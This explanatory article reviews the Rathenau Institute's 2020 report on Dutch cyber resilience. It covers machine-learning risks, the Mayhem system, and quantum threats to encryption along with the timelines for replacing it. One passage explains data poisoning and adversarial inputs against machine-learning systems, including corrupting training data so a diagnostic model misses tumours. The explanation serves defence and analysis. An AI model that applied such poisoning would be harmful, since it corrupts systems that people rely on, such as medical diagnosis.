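# Cyber Resilience with New Technology (2020): the Rathenau Institute report co-written by Geert Munnichs

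## What is the report, and how was it made?

*Cyberweerbaar met nieuwe technologie* (2020), by Pieter van Boheemen, Geert Munnichs and colleagues, is a Dutch policy report on how new technology can help a country withstand cyber attacks and computer failures. The Rathenau Institute in The Hague, a public body that studies the social effects of science and technology and organises debate about them, published it in June 2020. An English edition, *Cyber resilience with new technology*, followed in July. The report was requested by the Cyber Security Council (CSR, after its Dutch name), an independent body of senior people from government, business and science that advises the Dutch cabinet. The council wanted material for its own advice, which it gave in September 2020.

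The Dutch subtitle is *Kans en noodzaak van digitale innovatie* ("opportunity and necessity of digital innovation"), and the English one is *An opportunity and a necessity*. Both editions name the same six authors: Pieter van Boheemen, Geert Munnichs, Linda Kool, Gijs Diercks, Jurriën Hamer and Anouk Vos. The first five worked at the Rathenau Institute, and Vos came from the security firm Radically Open Security. All six are credited with the whole text, so its views are shared and not Munnichs's in particular.

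Readers easily confuse the 2020 report with an older Rathenau report on much the same subject, *Een nooit gelopen race* (2017), by Munnichs, Matthijs Kouw and Linda Kool. Munnichs and Kool worked on both reports, but Kouw co-wrote only the 2017 one.

### The 2017 report

The earlier study, titled *A never-ending race* (2017) in English, had different clients, the National Coordinator for Security and Counterterrorism (NCTV) and the intelligence service AIVD. They wanted to know which cyber threats the Netherlands would face up to 2020 and how well it could cope. The authors read the literature, drew on interviews with more than 25 experts and stakeholders, and held two workshops, in December 2016 and January 2017. (In its message to parliament, *Extra maatregelen nodig tegen cyberdreigingen*, the Rathenau Instituut put the number of interviews at 36.) They concluded that the greatest threat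 came from foreign intelligence services, especially Russian and Chinese ones, while criminals were becoming more professional. Citizens, companies and public bodies often neglected updates, strong passwords and backups. Damage from online banking fraud fell from €35 million in 2011 to €3.7 million in 2015, after banks had warned their customers and started tracing suspect transactions. The criminals then moved on to corporate clients and bank staff, an example of the race in the study's title.

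Munnichs and colleagues saw a serious market failure in cheap devices connected to the internet. Fierce price competition left manufacturers with no reason to pay for security, and a hacked device could harm people other than its owner, for instance when attackers used thousands of such devices to knock a website offline. Munnichs and colleagues therefore wanted government to ensure that manufacturers met their duties of care, meaning their legal obligations to supply a secure product, and to check whether those duties and liability law needed changing. They also wanted open security standards written into law so that regulators could act against insecure products. For small and medium-sized firms, they proposed an independent centre for expertise and advice. Their other proposals included a yearly hack test in critical sectors such as energy and telecoms, and a government that set an example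 as a "launching customer", an early buyer whose orders help a new product reach the market.

The report appeared on 2 March 2017, according to HSD Foundation's *Governments and Businesses Inadequate Protected against Cyber Threats* (2017), and the advice centre soon gained political backing. In June, Hijink and Tellegen (2017), two members of the Dutch lower house, asked the government in *Nader gewijzigde motie van de leden Hijink en Tellegen* to explore a Digital Trust Centre with partners in society. In September, the economics minister told the house in a letter, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2017), that the cabinet would pay for one. The programme started in January 2018, according to the Digital Trust Center's (2019) timeline, and a later minister reported on its progress in another letter to the house, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). It is hard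 to say how much credit the Rathenau Institute can take, because Munnichs and colleagues themselves noted that small businesses were already calling for such a centre, and the minister pointed to the motion and to advice from the CSR.

The government was less enthusiastic about liability. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Veiligheid en Justitie* (2017), State Secretary Klaas Dijkhoff reviewed the existing grounds in Dutch law for claims against software makers (breach of contract, product liability and tort) and found that they left courts room to consider the particular features of software. He asked the CSR to advise on the Internet of Things, the everyday and industrial devices connected to the internet. In February 2018, the Rathenau Instituut's *Hand-out Cybersecurity* (2018), a paper for a parliamentary round table, compared the institute's proposals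 with what had happened since. The central bank had decided to stage test attacks on financial institutions, and the cabinet had announced a "roadmap" for secure hardware and software. The CSR had been pressing several of the same points.

### A fort and an immune system

Three years later, Van Boheemen and colleagues took the nature and scale of the threats as known, citing the 2017 report among others, and studied remedies. Their central question was how new technologies can help make the Netherlands more cyber resilient, with a focus on the public and private organisations that make up its vital infrastructure. They looked two to eight years ahead, or roughly 2022 to 2028 counting from publication. They also asked narrower questions about which developments to expect, how these would affect existing weaknesses, what opportunities they offered and on what conditions, whether vital organisations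 were already preparing for them, and what could be learned from other countries.

*Cyber Resilience with New Technology* generally uses "cyber security" to mean preventing damage. "Cyber resilience", the report's central term, also covers what happens after someone has got in or something has broken, which includes noticing the problem, containing it, repairing the damage and keeping the service running in the meantime. The report borrows a comparison with the human immune system, which cannot keep out every germ and much of whose work is fighting those already inside. Similarly, a hospital that fails to stop a ransomware attack still shows resilience if it restores its files from a backup within the hour.

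The comparison rests on a conclusion of the 2017 report, that absolute security does not exist. Cyber Resilience with New Technology still calls for the strongest possible basic defences, but adds the capacity to recover. It covers accidents, such as a botched software update or an outage at a cloud provider, as much as hacks. That is why it gives so much space to suppliers and to single points of failure, the components whose breakdown takes everything else down with them.

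The authors found "new" harder to define. Some of the experts they spoke to took it to mean ground-breaking research, while others took it to mean promising applications. The authors decided to judge technologies by their practical relevance in the Netherlands in the coming years. The Internet of Things was not new in 2020, but they included it because they expected it to grow so much that the country would have to rethink how it dealt with insecure devices. The quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to solve some mathematical problems much faster, was clearly new, but they did not expect anyone to use it successfully within eight years. They included it because it threatens the encryption in common use, and replacing that encryption takes so long that the work has to begin well before the machine exists.

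The authors say the quantum computer is in many respects the only development in the study that can be called "new"; a number of the others extend something older. Including these older developments is sensible in advice to a government, which has to deal with what is coming whether or not it is new. But it makes deciding what to include a matter of judgement. For example, the authors left out blockchain because they saw it as merely an application of encryption and distributed systems, and they left out wearables, voice assistants and virtual reality for similar reasons.

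### The technologies

Six new technologies made the list as possible means of increasing resilience.

| New technology | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|
| Machine learning (software that finds patterns in data and applies them to new data) | Monitor complex IT systems; detect weaknesses, failures and attacks; respond to incidents; spot deepfake videos |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Encrypt data in a way that a quantum computer cannot break |
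| Quantum communication | Reveal eavesdropping on a connection |
| 5G networks | Make mobile data traffic safer and more reliable, with authentication methods that operators can renew |
| LiFi | Send data safely over short distances by light |
| Distributed systems | Reduce the risk of large-scale failure by doing without a central point |

The report focuses mostly on machine learning and post-quantum cryptography, and the authors call each a necessity and an opportunity. It gives less attention to the other four technologies.

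5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, lets an operator separate data streams and determine more precisely who has access to what. Its designers also meant it to block fake transmission masts, which attackers use to intercept calls, but researchers found a way around that protection in 2019. Van Boheemen and colleagues thought it almost impossible to say in advance whether 5G would be more resilient than 4G.

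LiFi transmits data by switching LED lamps on and off faster than the eye can see. Because light does not pass through walls, an eavesdropper outside the room cannot pick up the signal. LiFi had no universal standard, so there was no agreement on how to authenticate users or encrypt the signal.

Quantum communication relies on the physical law that observing a quantum object changes it, so a sender can notice an interception and stop transmitting. Companies had been selling such systems for more than ten years, for fibre-optic links of up to several hundred kilometres, and in 2017 Chinese scientists covered more than 1,200 kilometres by satellite. Because the equipment was expensive and large, only industry and government used it. Post-quantum cryptography has a similar name but little to do with quantum communication. It uses harder mathematics and needs no quantum equipment.

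Distributed systems spread data and software over several computers or suppliers, so that the service survives if one drops out. Netflix already ran this way on tens of thousands of computers. Groups of organisations had only experimented with such systems, partly because public bodies were reluctant to join a partnership with no central point of contact.

The authors also listed nine existing technologies alongside these six, from basic security measures and encryption to open source software, which they thought organisations used too little. The interviews help explain why a study of new technology listed more existing technologies than new ones.

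### How the authors worked

The authors combined desk research with interviews and three workshops, held on 31 January, 21 February and 17 June 2019. Before each workshop, participants received a paper with the results so far. After the last one, the authors did more reading and a few more interviews. An appendix names 23 interviewees and also lists the AIVD, which was a client as well as a source.

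Many of the interviewees did not much like the question. Their first reaction was often that resilience is more an organisational issue than a technological one. Others objected that looking for opportunities made little sense without a clear view of the threats, or that new solutions were pointless while many organisations failed to take basic measures. When the interviewers pressed on, they got a wide range of suggestions in no order of priority, which the workshops then gave some structure. To its credit, the report includes all this. It also addresses the objections, with one chapter on existing technology and another on the conditions, including organisational ones, under which any technology helps.

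The two lists of participants include 38 named outsiders, three of whom are on both. The range is good for a study of this size. It includes the police's high-tech crime team, Europol, the central bank, the grid operators TenneT and Stedin, several universities and the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, but no hospital or drinking-water company. Eight of the 38 worked for companies that sell digital products, networks or security services: KPN, Philips, Thales, Microsoft, the security firm Fox-IT (two people) and Radically Open Security (two colleagues of Vos). These people know the technology well and stand to gain if demand for it grows. There is little sign that this interest biased the report. The authors name Microsoft among the few companies that dominate the cloud market, and treat the tendency to rely on a single supplier as a serious risk.

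The authors also discussed their progress several times with the secretariat of the CSR, which commissioned the report, and with members of its subcommittee on new technologies. Elly van den Heuvel of the CSR took part in the workshops, as did officials from the NCTV and the ministries of defence, economic affairs and justice, so part of the government receiving the advice helped to shape it. This is normal for commissioned policy research and probably made the report more usable, but it also makes the report harder to read as an outsider's assessment of Dutch policy.

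A more serious weakness is that readers cannot trace opinions to people. The authors call everyone they spoke to "the experts we consulted" and do not distinguish between interviews and workshops. When they write that "a number of" these experts doubted the wisdom of waiting for breakthroughs in quantum technology, that could be three people or fifteen, and they could be cryptographers or civil servants. Anonymity may have made the conversations franker, but the authors could have given counts without identifying anyone. They also did not have the experts rank the technologies or assign probabilities to them. For the 2017 report, the research firm Dialogic had at least analysed trends in existing figures, but the 2020 report includes no such analysis.

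The written sources also vary in quality. As evidence that airlines and aircraft makers are interested in LiFi, the report cites the annual LiFi conference, where such interest is to be expected. Many of the report's forecasts use phrases such as "is expected to" or "it is likely that", often leaving it unclear whether the expectation is the authors' own, an interviewee's or a market researcher's. Few forecasts give a date more precise than the horizon of two to eight years.

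## What does the report say about AI and connected devices?

According to *Cyber resilience with new technology*, about 17 billion devices were connected to the internet in 2018. Ten billion were smartphones, tablets, laptops and PCs. The other seven billion ranged from thermostats and cars to pacemakers and insulin pumps, and Van Boheemen and colleagues expected this second group to at least double within five years.

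The number of connected devices did grow. The report's figures come from *State of the IoT 2018* (2018) by the market research firm IoT Analytics, which also forecast 22 billion such devices by 2025. The firm's *State of IoT 2024* (2024) counted 16.6 billion at the end of 2023, well over twice the 2018 figure, and IoT Analytics (2026) put the total at 21.1 billion at the end of 2025. The firm was checking its own forecast, but another firm, Transforma Insights, also arrived at 21 billion for 2025. The totals depend on what one counts. IoT Analytics treats a gateway as one device and leaves out the wired sensors behind it, which came to another 23.4 billion in 2023.

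Many of these devices act on the physical world, so a hack or a fault can hurt people. The report's examples include digital locks and the brakes of self-driving cars. Devices also rely on each other. A self-driving car needs correct data from satellites and roadside sensors, and one wrong reading can cause an accident. As more electricity comes from scattered sources and more cars need charging, operators cannot manage the power grid without digital control, and if that control fails, the power can go out.

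The security of connected devices has not kept up because manufacturers gain little by paying for it and customers do not ask for it, a market failure that Munnichs and colleagues had described in 2017. The Mirai botnet was a network of hundreds of thousands of hijacked devices controlled by attackers. The owner of a hijacked device may never notice that it is being used in an attack.

Attackers can also get into a well-defended organisation through a weak supplier of software, equipment, storage or cloud services. The report includes an anecdote about hackers who got into a casino through the system that ran its aquarium. A better example comes from researchers at the security firm Kaspersky Lab, who found that attackers could reach owners of Asus devices through Asus's own update tool. An energy company's resilience therefore depends partly on firms outside the energy sector. This makes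 it harder to separate "vital sectors" from the rest of the economy, and the NCTV now speaks of vital processes and vital suppliers instead.

### Three risks of machine learning

The report argues that machine learning makes this exposure worse because attackers can use it to find poorly protected systems and devices automatically and exploit them in large numbers, even through old weaknesses. In 2020 this was mostly a prediction. The report described no such attack, and *Enhance cyber resilience with new technology*, a summary the Rathenau Instituut published with it, called it "only a matter of time". Criminals without technical skills could already buy ready-made attacks on underground markets.

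The second risk is deepfakes, videos in which software makes a real person appear to say things they never said. In 2018 a Flemish political party distributed a video that appeared to show Donald Trump calling on Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. A year later, researchers presented a method that let a user edit a video's transcript to produce a new video of the same person speaking the edited text. Fake social media accounts could then spread such videos.

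Van Boheemen and colleagues discussed two remedies. One is software that detects forgeries. MediFor, a system from DARPA, the US military's research agency, looks for odd lighting on faces and compares the weather in a photo with the records for that place and time. The authors expected forgers to adapt to every check. They also doubted that social media platforms, which aim to spread information quickly, would hold videos back for inspection. Detection does little good once a video has spread. They thought online news sites were more likely to use the software.

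The other remedy, the digital signature, is older. A news organisation attaches a code to its photos and videos that only it can produce. Anyone can then check where a file came from and whether somebody has changed it, however convincing a forgery looks. But the report goes too far when it says that readers can check the origin of a news report "and hence the reliability". A signature shows who published something, not whether it is true, and the Flemish party could have signed its Trump video. The report itself acknowledges that people may sign unreliable material. It adds that signatures work only if they are widely used, and at the time few publishers used them. It suggests that public bodies encourage or require them, and that the EU consider binding rules for media companies if self-regulation fails.

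The third risk lies in the learning software itself, whose results depend on the quality of its data. The data may contain unintended bias, or an attacker may corrupt them, which the report calls data poisoning. The report gives the examples of facial recognition that fails on photos with added "noise" (small changes that the human eye does not notice), medical software that reaches a wrong diagnosis from scans altered in the same way, and a Tesla model that changed lanes because of stickers on the road.

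In the report's examples, the attacker leaves the trained system alone and alters the scan or the road so that a normally sound system misreads it. Specialists call such an altered input an adversarial example, and the attacker needs one for each scan or stretch of road. Data poisoning, in the usual sense, happens earlier, while a system is learning. Someone who slips mislabelled scans into a diagnostic program's training data can teach it to overlook a certain tumour, and the program will then repeat the mistake in every hospital that uses it.

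The two problems call for different defences. An organisation can guard against poisoning by controlling where its training data come from and who can change them. To guard against stickers on a road, a carmaker needs software that copes with strange inputs, or a second source of information such as a map. Van Boheemen and colleagues later mention research into keeping training data free of pollution and bias, which is worthwhile but would have done little about the stickers or the altered scans.

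### Four uses in defence

Defenders can also use machine learning, and the report describes four ways. The simplest is to map a network. In schools and care institutions, people keep connecting their own phones and laptops, and administrators lose track of them. Software can find the unknown devices and, after an incident, show which parts of the network need repair. The report does not call for a human to check the map, but it requires a good map before any software may respond to attacks by itself, because the software might otherwise switch off something that other systems need.

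A more ambitious use of AI is finding and repairing flaws in software. Large programs contain millions of lines of code, far more than people can check by hand. In 2020 automatic repair was still experimental, and according to the report, human experts would still have to find new, unknown flaws.

Cyber Resilience with New Technology also questioned whether automatic repair was always legal. Under the EU directive on the legal protection of computer programs, users need the owner's consent to modify software. Article 5 exempts changes that users need in order to run the program, including error corrections, but it does not cover distributing the improved version. A security company that sent a repaired program to a hundred hospitals might therefore break the law, although a hospital could repair its own copy. The problem does not affect manufacturers who repair their own products, or software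 whose licence allows changes. The report advised the government to clarify the law.

The third use, detecting incidents, was already common. For years, banks had used software that learns a customer's habits and blocks unusual card payments. Similar software can recognise users by their typing speed or mouse movements, and ask for extra identification when someone opens financial records they don't normally look at. Large organisations often centralise this work in a security operations centre, a team that monitors their systems. These teams would welcome help with sorting alerts, since administrators missed 70 per cent of the technical reports of data leaks in Verizon research cited in the report. Staff still have to judge whether an irregularity is a real incident, and the authors considered human judgement essential against advanced attacks on a particular target. For households and small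 firms, the extra work was a reason not to use such products.

When an attack comes from hundreds of thousands of devices at once, nobody can respond by hand. *Cyber Resilience with New Technology* therefore expected more automation of existing defences, such as luring attackers to a decoy, diverting their traffic, or disconnecting the part of the system under attack. It was much more cautious about striking back, where it expected people to stay involved. Dutch law treats entering a computer without the owner's consent as hacking. A defender may disable an attacker's tools inside its own network, but networks are so entangled that it is hard to tell where its own ends. Automatic counterattacks could also escalate. The intelligence services have wider powers, but they must keep their tapping as targeted as possible, which limits how far they can automate.

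### Mayhem at DEF CON

The report's main example of automatic repair is Mayhem, a system developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their company, ForAllSecure. In August 2016 it won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between seven computer systems working without human help, and earned the company $2 million. Brumley (2018), who led the Mayhem team, described the contest in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*. DARPA sent each system flawed programs, and for more than 95 rounds the systems had to find the flaws, repair their own copies and attack those of their rivals. A system lost points if a repair slowed a program down or broke it, so Mayhem sometimes did better by leaving a flaw in place.

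After winning the final, Mayhem played against 14 human teams in the traditional contest at DEF CON, the hackers' conference in Las Vegas that also hosted the final. It came last, with 72,047 points against the winners' 113,555, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), the organisers' official results. Before play began, DARPA (2016) had quoted its programme manager as saying that any result above last place "would be shocking". Van Boheemen and colleagues wrongly say that Mayhem also did better than humans at DEF CON, probably because they confused the two contests.

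Still, the team just above Mayhem had only 73,368 points, and Brumley reported that Mayhem was ahead of some teams on two of the three days. Members of Mayhem's team and the winning human team gave Vamosi more detail in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a ForAllSecure podcast. The organisers' traffic data had sender and receiver swapped. Human players noticed this and corrected for it, but Mayhem could not interpret the data until one of its developers had spent much of a night on the problem. The contest also had about a dozen very hard programs, whereas DARPA's had around a hundred easier ones. However, Mayhem exploited a bug that a well-known hacker on the winning team had found but was still struggling to use. Rival teams also copied Mayhem's repairs, trusting them not to contain a back door.

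The report is also confusing about what Mayhem could find. It quotes Mayhem's makers on the "previously unknown vulnerabilities" it discovered, but then says that Mayhem recognises only known ones. According to Brumley's article, Mayhem looked only for the kinds of flaw it was programmed to look for, but it found new cases of them. In one study, the team ran it on 37,391 programs for Debian, a free operating system, and found 13,875 new bugs at a cost of 28 cents each. Mayhem could not invent a new kind of attack, such as working out a secret from the time a program takes to answer.

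Mayhem showed that software could find and repair flaws on a large scale, but it was weak evidence for what machine learning would add. In the DARPA contest it found 67 per cent of its bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. It found the rest by symbolic execution, a way of calculating which inputs would lead a program down each possible path. Neither method requires learning from data. In IoT World Today's *Startup Creates Application Security Tools to Scale*, Brumley preferred the term "autonomous security" to "artificial intelligence" and said that the work did not depend on deep neural networks. Machine learning may have played a minor part, since techpartner.news' *Welcome to the new world of cybersecurity artificial intelligence* mentions a neural network that fed misinformation to rivals.

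*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, a 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, says that AI agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers" and that their abilities are well beyond those shown in 2016. Some of the tools are free, and one uses a language model to automate an attack from beginning to end. The 2020 report was right about the direction, but the role it reserved for human experts, finding what the machines could not, shrank faster than expected.

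### Automation and the basics

Van Boheemen and colleagues call automatic defence a necessity. They argue that attackers will use machine learning to launch more attacks, and more advanced ones, that people working by hand will not be able to keep up, and that defenders will therefore have to automate too. The first two predictions have held up well. The conclusion also seems right, but automation may not be enough to restore the balance between attackers and defenders.

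One reason for doubt is a 2016 warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that finding flaws is fairly easy to automate but repairing them is harder (Fortune, 2016). Some connected devices cannot receive repairs remotely. Better software has made repairs easier to write, but somebody still has to test and install them. The consultancy Deloitte, which has an interest in selling help with this, writes that the newest models can find serious flaws in hours, while most organisations take weeks to fix them. It blames slow testing and approval, fragile old systems and unclear responsibilities. This supports the interviewees who objected at the start that resilience is mainly an organisational matter.

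It also supports the report's other argument, that new technology has little point while organisations neglect older measures such as strong passwords, two-factor login (which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone), prompt updates and back-ups. An automated attacker can try the same known weakness on a million systems with almost no effort, and each of these measures either removes an easy target or limits the damage. Updates have become more urgent since 2020, because publishing the details of a flaw can now help attackers almost at once. The Schneier on Security essay describes a research team that quickly reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information.

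"Little point" is too strong, though. Banks' automatic payment checks protect customers with terrible passwords, and are useful because people are careless. Updates cannot help against a flaw the manufacturer does not yet know about, so organisations need detection to notice the attack and back-ups to recover from it. The two approaches are more independent than the report suggests, and a hospital with a limited budget would do well to start with back-ups.

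On 12 January 2026, the Cyber Security Raad, the government advisory council that had commissioned the 2020 report, wrote to Rianne Letschert, who was leading the talks on a new Dutch cabinet. (The letter is misdated 2025.) The council warned that malicious actors, mostly states, were already using AI to carry out attacks autonomously, and that these attacks were faster and larger than ordinary ones. Citing unnamed experts, it said there was a real chance that increasingly sophisticated AI attacks would flood the Netherlands within five years. It added that Dutch defence plans were not ready for this, partly because the Netherlands and the EU lacked expertise in such attacks.

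The Cyber Security Raad's letter was a request for money, which is a reason to read its warnings with some care. The council asked for €690 million in recurring funds, of which €25 million, less than 4 per cent, was for knowledge and products to recognise and stop AI attacks. It wanted more than twice as much, €60 million, for protecting citizens against cybercrime, including better advice on basic measures. The council noted that years of campaigns to make people more careful had not stopped cybercrime from growing. Manufacturers may achieve more than another campaign would by building basic measures into their products, as new EU law will require.

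## What does the report say about quantum computers and encryption?

In the 2020 report, Van Boheemen and colleagues expected quantum computers to make existing encryption obsolete "from one day to the next". The Dutch central government uses encryption to keep secrets, check passports, log citizens in to its DigiD service and control who can operate bridges and flood barriers. *Focus op quantum bij de rijksoverheid*, a Security Management article about a Netherlands Court of Audit investigation, warns that foreign governments with quantum computers could break this encryption.

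The Dutch intelligence service AIVD (2014) had already described the quantum computer, in an information sheet, as a problem for anyone who wants to protect information for a long time.

### What a quantum computer can break

The report does not distinguish between two main types of encryption, which a quantum computer would affect very differently. Symmetric encryption, such as the widely used AES, locks and unlocks data with the same secret key. Public-key encryption locks a message with a public key, which anyone can use, and unlocks it with a private key.

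RSA, the best-known public-key method, relies on a number *n*, the product of two large primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Multiplying the primes is easy, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from a 2,048-bit *n* (617 digits) in a reasonable time.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor devised a way for a quantum computer to find the prime factors of a number *n*. The method uses the remainders left after dividing *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on by *n*, where *a* is another number. The remainders repeat after some number of steps, *r*, which can usually be used to calculate the primes. If *n* is 15 and *a* is 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then 7 again, so *r* is 4. Half of 4 is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. With a 2,048-bit *n*,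 the sequence is far too long for an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can work on a combination of many exponents at once and make the wrong answers cancel each other out, until a measurement yields enough information to find *r*. A variant of the method breaks the other public-key systems in common use.

Symmetric encryption has no such repeating pattern to exploit. The best known general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, cuts the number of search steps to roughly its square root. Finding a 128-bit key then takes about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, which is a serious loss of security, but finding a 256-bit key still takes about 2¹²⁸. A factsheet from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore passes on the advice to use 256-bit keys for AES.

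This affects what organisations have to replace. A hospital archive encrypted with a 256-bit AES key that is never sent to anyone is in little danger. Internet traffic is in much more danger, because browsers and websites normally use public-key methods to agree on an AES key. An attacker who has recorded the whole exchange could use Shor's algorithm to recover that key and read everything encrypted with it. Van Boheemen and colleagues were right to worry about traffic, but their advice to re-encrypt or destroy every copy made with the old technology is too sweeping.

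The report recommends digital signatures against deepfakes, but its passages on quantum computers do not mention signatures and so miss a risk. Signatures also use public-key methods, so someone with a quantum computer could forge a manufacturer's signature and pass off malicious software as an update.

### Harvest and decrypt

Attackers can collect encrypted data now, before they have a quantum computer, and read it once the encryption can be broken. Some of the experts consulted for the report warned of this approach, known as "harvest and decrypt". According to the report, medical files and trade secrets could still do harm if decrypted after thirty years.

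Van Boheemen told the journalist Lynsey Dubbeld in an interview for the magazine *Security Management* that there were already signs of such collecting, but he did not say what they were. The European Commission's web page *Post-Quantum Cryptography* also describes such attacks as "already likely occurring". Firm evidence is hard to find because copying encrypted traffic leaves the original untouched.

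The report gives two estimates of when a usable quantum computer will arrive. A committee of the US National Academies considered it "very unlikely" within ten years, and "some estimates", for which the report names no source, put it at least 20 to 30 years away. The report also says that replacing the encryption could easily take twenty years, so some organisations might still be using the old kind in year 19. The table shows how long a harvested file that has to stay secret for thirty years would be readable while still sensitive.

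| | File sent today | File sent in year 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine arrives in year 20 | Last 10 years | 29 years |
| Machine arrives in year 30 | 0 years | 19 years |

The general rule, which is not in the report, is known as Mosca's inequality, after the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break the current encryption. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some data will be exposed. With the report's figures, *x* + *y* is 50, and *z* is 20 or 30. Even if *z* is 30, an organisation whose data must stay secret for thirty years would have had to finish replacing its encryption by the day the report came out.

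The advice to start early was sound, even on the report's longer estimates. Starting early was much less urgent for data that lose their value within a week, such as an order for office chairs. In the interview, Van Boheemen suggested that boards ask how bad it would be if their data became public in ten, twenty or thirty years, and whether someone could then blackmail them or take away their competitive position.

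Dubbeld's article also describes a "nightmare scenario" and a "dream scenario". In the nightmare, quantum computers decipher everything from WhatsApp messages to credit card details and medical files. In the dream, everyone has invested in new encryption in time, and all encrypted information stays safe. Dubbeld attributes both scenarios to the report, but the English edition does not use these names. The dream scenario is too optimistic, because new encryption protects new messages and the copies an organisation still controls, but not copies that an attacker took years ago.

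### How large a machine?

Van Boheemen told Dubbeld that the breakthrough could come tomorrow or take thirty years or more, and that some people doubted it would come at all. Since then, researchers have sharply lowered their estimates of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break RSA.

These estimates count physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Qubits make frequent errors, so a machine has to combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. In 2021 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå published a design that would break 2,048-bit RSA in eight hours, using 20 million physical qubits to form about 6,200 logical ones. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that fewer than a million physical qubits could do it in less than a week.

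The estimated number of qubits fell again in 2026. In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent, Chandra and colleagues (2026) calculated that fewer than 100,000 qubits could do it in a month, or 139,000 in a week. In October, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) arrived at about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*. The reference list of *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) includes a paper by Madelyn Cain and colleagues whose title gives a figure of "as few as 10,000" atomic qubits for running Shor's algorithm.

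The lowest figures assume better or more complicated hardware. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that their "cat qubits" never suffer one of the two main types of error. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and nobody has yet simulated its error correction extensively. Gidney's reduction is more significant because he improved the method while keeping the hardware assumptions of the 2021 design.

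AI has begun to help with this work. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes using language models to search for more efficient circuits. The search brought the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation, below one billion, compared with 2.7 billion in the 2021 design.

All these results are calculations, and the machine has not been built, but they weaken the case for assuming that it is decades away. The report advised the government to monitor progress closely. That now has to include mathematics as well as hardware, since a better method can make the machine possible sooner even if the hardware doesn't improve. TNO (2026), the Dutch applied research organisation, has explored four scenarios for 2035, only fifteen years after the report, in which the Netherlands and other countries do or do not have access to a machine that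 can run Shor's algorithm. These scenarios are not forecasts.

### Twenty years of replacement

The report's twenty-year estimate is based on the number of steps involved. Experts first have to agree on standards. Developers then build these into programming languages, protocols and chips, and suppliers put the results into their products. Users have to install the updates, and they can switch off the old system only when nearly everyone has done so. An organisation cannot do this alone, because the others it communicates with have to change too.

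Organisations then have to deal with old copies of their data, but Van Boheemen pointed out in the interview that those which have shared data with outside parties may not know where it all is. He added that some devices may lack the computing power for the new encryption, in which case their owners will have to replace them.

The report cites MD5 as a precedent and calls it an encryption technology, but MD5 is a hash function. It turns a file into a short fingerprint that users can check to see whether the file has been changed, and there is no key for recovering the contents. According to the report, researchers found a flaw in MD5 in 2005, but Microsoft did not disable it in Windows until 2014. The example still shows how long a technology can stay in use after experts know it is unsafe. But it has little bearing on harvested data, because a fingerprint does not keep anything secret.

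The report contains two better comparisons, in a passage on internet protocols. IPv6, the successor to the common internet protocol, had reached only 25 per cent of the web in ten years. HTTPS, which encrypts the connection to a website, spread to more than 90 per cent of sites within a few years, after Google's browser began warning users about sites without it. A few large companies can therefore make part of the work go much faster. They can do much less about a pacemaker or a power station's control system built to run for decades, and twenty years is more plausible there.

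### Should the Netherlands have waited for NIST?

In 2020 the main effort to choose new methods was a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government body. Van Boheemen and colleagues thought the result might not come before 2024. They asked why the EU was leaving the initiative to NIST when European or international standards bodies could have taken it. They concluded that the Netherlands, or preferably the EU, should take its own initiatives without waiting and use quantum-resistant encryption wherever possible, starting with "crown jewels" such as state secrets.

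The report's date was about right. NIST chose four methods in July 2022 and published standards for three of them on 13 August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for digital signatures. NIST (2024) called them "ready for immediate use" and noted that some experts expected a code-breaking machine within a decade. The fourth standard was still in development, according to NIST's web page *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), last updated in June 2026. In March 2025 NIST also selected HQC, another method for agreeing on keys, and SecurityWeek reported that the final version should follow in 2027.

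The contest was less American than the report's complaint suggests. Andreas Hülsing of Eindhoven University of Technology, who took part in one of the report's workshops, helped design SPHINCS+, the basis of one of the signature standards. Léo Ducas of the research institute CWI in Amsterdam and Peter Schwabe of Radboud University helped design the methods behind the other two standards. The report mentioned that Dutch institutions were competing and described their knowledge as an opportunity for Dutch companies.

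Part of the advice was good, because an organisation can list its encrypted data, find out which suppliers it depends on and decide what to protect first without knowing which encryption method will win the contest. Choosing a method early was riskier. In 2022, while SIKE was still a candidate, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke a version of it in about an hour on a single processor core. An organisation that had relied on SIKE alone would have been worse off than with RSA. It could have avoided this by combining the old and new encryption, so that an attacker had to break both. The report does not discuss this option.

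A separate European standard would also have made it harder for European systems to communicate with others. The Dutch government sided with NIST. In September 2024 the interior minister told members of parliament, in written answers recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), that there was much confidence in NIST's process because it was open, and that European universities had been closely involved. The minister added that other European standards bodies were doing nothing substantial in this field, and that the first final standards were expected later that year, although NIST had published them six weeks earlier.

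### Deadlines

Europe did take the lead on planning the change. In April 2024 the Commission recommended a joint approach, and in June 2025 the member states adopted a roadmap that a group chaired by Germany, France and the Netherlands had drawn up. Da Pieve (2026) set out its deadlines in a presentation for the Commission:

- By the end of 2026, every member state should have a plan.
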